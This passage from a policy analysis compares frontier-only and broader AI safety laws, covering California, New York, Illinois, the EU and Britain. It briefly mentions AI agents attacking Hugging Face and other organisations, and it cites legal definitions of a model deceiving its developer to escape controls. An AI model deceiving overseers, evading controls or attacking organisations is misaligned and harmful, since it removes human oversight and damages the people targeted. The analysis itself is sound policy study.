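| California, SB 1047 | Frontier-only: models that cost over $100 million to train and pass a computing threshold | February to September 2024; vetoed after nearly 8 months | Take safety precautions before training, and do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk |
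| California, SB 53 | Frontier-only: the fullest duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million | January to September 2025; enacted after nearly 9 months | Publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier-only: the largest developers | March to December 2025; enacted after just over 9 months | Publish and follow detailed safety plans, and report incidents within 72 hours |
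| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier-only: developers with revenue above $500 million | February to July 2026; enacted after 5 months, counting from an earlier bill of the same name | Similar to California's SB 53, with a yearly outside audit |
| EU AI Act | Combined: banned practices, high-risk uses and general-purpose models | April 2021 to June 2024; adopted after nearly 38 months | Varies by use; developers of the riskiest general-purpose models must assess and reduce the risks |

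Canada's combined bill, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, was packaged with privacy reform and died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025, two and a half years after its introduction.

The table overstates the advantage of the narrow laws. The EU's Act needed the support of a majority of member governments as well as the European Parliament, and it does far more than any of the state laws. It would have been slower to pass even if the number of subjects made no difference.

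### California's veto and what followed

California's legislature passed SB 1047, a frontier-only bill, by wide margins in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Senator Scott Wiener had introduced the bill on 7 February. The state Senate passed it by 32 votes to 1, the Assembly by 48 to 16, and the Senate approved the amended text by 30 to 9 (Bustamante, 2024).

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected to the bill's focus on the largest models. He thought it could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also complained that it ignored whether a system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He had signed 17 other AI bills within a month, which he described as addressing specific, known risks. This looks like good evidence that frontier-only laws fare worse, since he approved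 laws on present harms and rejected the one on future catastrophes.

But a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which also applied only to frontier models and imposed its fullest duties only on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. If narrow scope had been his main objection, one would expect him to have vetoed that bill too.

SB 53 differed from SB 1047 much more in its duties than in its scope. SB 1047 would have required developers to hire outside auditors, withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk and be able to shut a model down completely. A first offence could have cost a developer up to 10 per cent of its spending on computing to train the model, or $10 million on spending of $100 million. SB 53 left developers to write their own safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation for not publishing or following them. The Assembly Committee on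 Privacy and Consumer Protection called this a "very light-touch approach" in *SB 53* (2025), its analysis for legislators.

OpenAI and much of Silicon Valley had resisted SB 1047, according to *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024). *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reported that Anthropic backed SB 53, while Meta and OpenAI made approving remarks without campaigning for it. Several trade associations still opposed SB 53, arguing in part that it should also cover risky models from small companies. That change would have widened the law, though the groups wanted lighter obligations.

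SB 53 also won support from groups whose main concerns it did not regulate. The committee's list of more than 50 supporters includes the state's union federation, Common Sense Media, Mothers Against Media Addiction and Oakland Privacy, alongside AI safety groups such as Redwood Research. None of the bill's main duties protects workers from dismissal or children from chatbots. These groups may have valued its whistleblower protections, or seen it as a precedent for regulating technology companies.

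The bill did offer some potential allies a stake through CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers. It provided for a plan to build the cluster, within the University of California if possible. The university supported the bill, and unions would fill three of the 14 seats on the planning group. Wiener could offer these benefits without adding a dispute as difficult as copyright.

Supporters accepted weaker duties in exchange for this breadth. Legislators removed compulsory audits and narrowed the incidents that developers had to report. Under the final definitions, losing control of a model counts as an incident if it causes death or injury. An escape can also count if the model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and so shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents might have met that description when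 they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, but the company could plausibly have disputed this.

California has since moved back towards stronger rules. In September 2026, after AI agents had attacked real organisations, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop safety plans that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). That month the state also passed SB 813, a law to recognise independent AI evaluators. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) notes that the law does not require developers to use one.

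The recommendations Newsom published in November went further. The expert panel behind them suggested that the state might assign auditors so that companies could not choose their own, and proposed cutting the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reported that legislators could introduce bills from 7 December. If they adopt these proposals, SB 53, the weak law of 2025, will have been a useful first step. Otherwise, critics can fairly say that it gave developers a reputation for being regulated while requiring little of them.

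### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course. Legislators passed it in June 2025 with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December after negotiating significant changes that brought it closer to California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026). The maximum fine for later violations fell to $3 million.

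New York still kept some stronger provisions, including an enforcement office funded by fees on developers and a 72-hour deadline for developers to report safety incidents. In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), the bill's sponsors said that lobbyists and venture capitalists had spent millions trying to block or weaken it. This is the winning side's account, but it fits Olson's point about small groups with a lot to lose.

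Illinois comes closest to a direct comparison, because its Senate had both kinds of bill in the same session. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3261* (2026) would have required frontier developers and large chatbot providers to publish plans covering both frontier safety and child protection. The Senate sent it to its committee on AI and social media on 18 February 2026, and it appears to have gone no further. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026) dealt only with frontier models. Legislators dropped it too, but a measure with the same title passed as SB 315.

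SB 315 began in January 2025 as a technical change to a law on predatory loans, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)*. Legislators replaced its contents with the AI measure, which the Senate passed on 21 May 2026. Only five senators opposed it, the House passed it unanimously, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. Reusing an existing bill saved time, and British ministers did something similar when they added a clause to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill.

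The fate of the combined bill is weak evidence against combined laws, because its sponsors may have preferred the narrower text for tactical reasons and legislators could pursue child protection separately. But the comparison shows that a frontier safety bill could win votes in Illinois without child protection provisions.

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315, even though it was the first state law to require yearly audits, which begin in 2028. OpenAI told legislators that matching laws in the three states could create a de facto national standard, which it preferred to a patchwork. Dougherty (2026) reported in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* that the trade group TechNet objected that auditors would have to make subjective judgements without national standards. She also quoted Scott Wisor of the advocacy group Secure AI, who helped shape the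 bill. He pointed out that the audits check only whether a company follows its own framework, which might be inadequate.

### How the EU added general-purpose models

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. The proposal regulated AI by use, with strict rules for areas such as recruitment and policing, and had no separate regime for general-purpose models. Member governments and the European Parliament added one during the negotiations, and public excitement over ChatGPT made it a priority.

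The EU's AI Act now requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, and reserves its stricter duties for models that pose "systemic risk". A model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold for a frontier model, falls into this group by default. The EU can also consider other measures, such as the number of business users, and a scientific panel can alert it to risky models below the threshold. This flexibility partly addresses Newsom's complaint about laws that look only at size.

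The EU's AI Act was already well advanced when concern about powerful models rose, so supporters of frontier rules could add them to it without persuading the Commission to start a new law. But in November 2023 France, Germany and Italy objected to binding rules for the models underlying tools like ChatGPT and preferred codes of conduct. The dispute threatened negotiations on the whole Act until the two sides reached a deal in December.

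The EU also put copyright and model safety into one law, which Labour's ministers could not do. The EU law requires developers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and to publish a summary of their training material. But the EU had already settled the harder question of whether developers may copy works for data mining unless the owner objects, in a 2019 directive. British ministers were still arguing about that question when they reportedly widened their bill. A combined law may be much harder to pass when it has to settle a new dispute than when it gathers rules that politicians have already agreed.

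### Home industry, federal pressure and control of the agenda

The cases differ in several ways unrelated to scope. In 2024 Newsom said California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Their presence gave opponents of SB 1047 influence, and Nancy Pelosi and other members of Congress from the state joined the opposition. It also means that a Californian rule can reach a company's laboratories. In the EU, France and Germany had their own model developers to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha.

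Britain has important laboratories but, as Narayan told MPs, no frontier company of its own. A frontier law would therefore threaten fewer domestic firms than the EU Act did in France, which should have made it easier to pass. But ministers wanted American investment and access to American models, so foreign companies could influence them even without a strong domestic industry. New York and Illinois legislated without being the main home of frontier AI. Both had California's text to copy, and Britain has had it since September 2025.

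Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act eight days after Trump issued an executive order intended to curb state AI laws (Levi, Cruz Melendez et al., 2026, *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law*). The order did not stop New York or, later, Illinois. Federal inaction helped the bills' sponsors, who could argue that Congress had left a gap for the states to fill. In Britain, the national government had failed to act, and nobody else could fill the gap.

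Control of the agenda probably matters most. Wiener did not need Newsom's permission to introduce SB 1047 or bring it to a vote. Once it passed, Newsom could stop it only with a veto, because a bill he ignored would have become law. He vetoed it, gave his reasons publicly, and then set up an expert group whose report helped shape SB 53. The veto delayed Californian legislation by exactly a year, but Wiener still had a text, a list of objections and a process for answering them.

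New York gives its governor more control. According to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*, legislators by convention send a bill only when the governor asks for it, which can take until the end of the year, and the governor can negotiate changes before signing. Governor Hochul used that time to weaken the RAISE Act, but she still had to decide on a bill that both houses had passed.

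British ministers control most of the time in the Commons, so they could let Chris Holmes's bill lapse without having to veto it and postpone their own without publishing it.

### What the British case can and cannot show

Britain's experience supports the claim that a frontier-only bill is easy to postpone. Labour had a manifesto promise, a large majority and a modest plan, and no company is known to have campaigned openly against that plan in 2024. Ministers still missed the plan's first deadlines, and they faced almost no political consequences for it.

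Concern about present harms had not produced a general AI law either. Ritchie and colleagues write that British policymakers concentrated on bias, data protection and other immediate problems before 2022. In 2016 a Commons committee wanted further study before regulation, and in 2018 a Lords committee recommended a voluntary code. Successive governments then relied on existing regulators. Six years of attention to present harms did not produce the broad coalition that a combined law is supposed to attract.

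Widening the British bill to cover copyright does not seem to have won the testing duty any new supporters, partly because there was no published bill to support. In California, unions and children's groups could read SB 53 before deciding whether to endorse it. Perhaps similar British groups would have backed a short frontier bill, but nobody could find out without a text.

It is equally hard to say how Parliament would have treated either version, because the narrow plan and the wide one both stalled inside government before reaching a committee or a vote. The same prime minister and technology secretary decided on both within a year, and the government feared upsetting Washington each time. Any of these factors could have stopped both plans, so comparing them is little help in judging the effect of scope.

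The American cases have limits as evidence. New York and Illinois borrowed from California, so the three successes are not fully independent. All three states had Democratic governors. The comparison also favours proposals that were formally introduced. Other governments may have quietly abandoned frontier bills before that stage, as Britain did, leaving no legislative record.

In 2024 the Tony Blair Institute advised ministers to pair any narrow frontier bill with a timetable for dealing with other gaps in AI regulation and more money for existing regulators. Groups worried about discrimination or misinformation would then have had a reason to let the frontier bill go first, provided they trusted ministers to keep to the timetable. California did something similar without a formal plan by passing separate laws on deepfakes, children, workers and data centres while it negotiated over frontier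 models.
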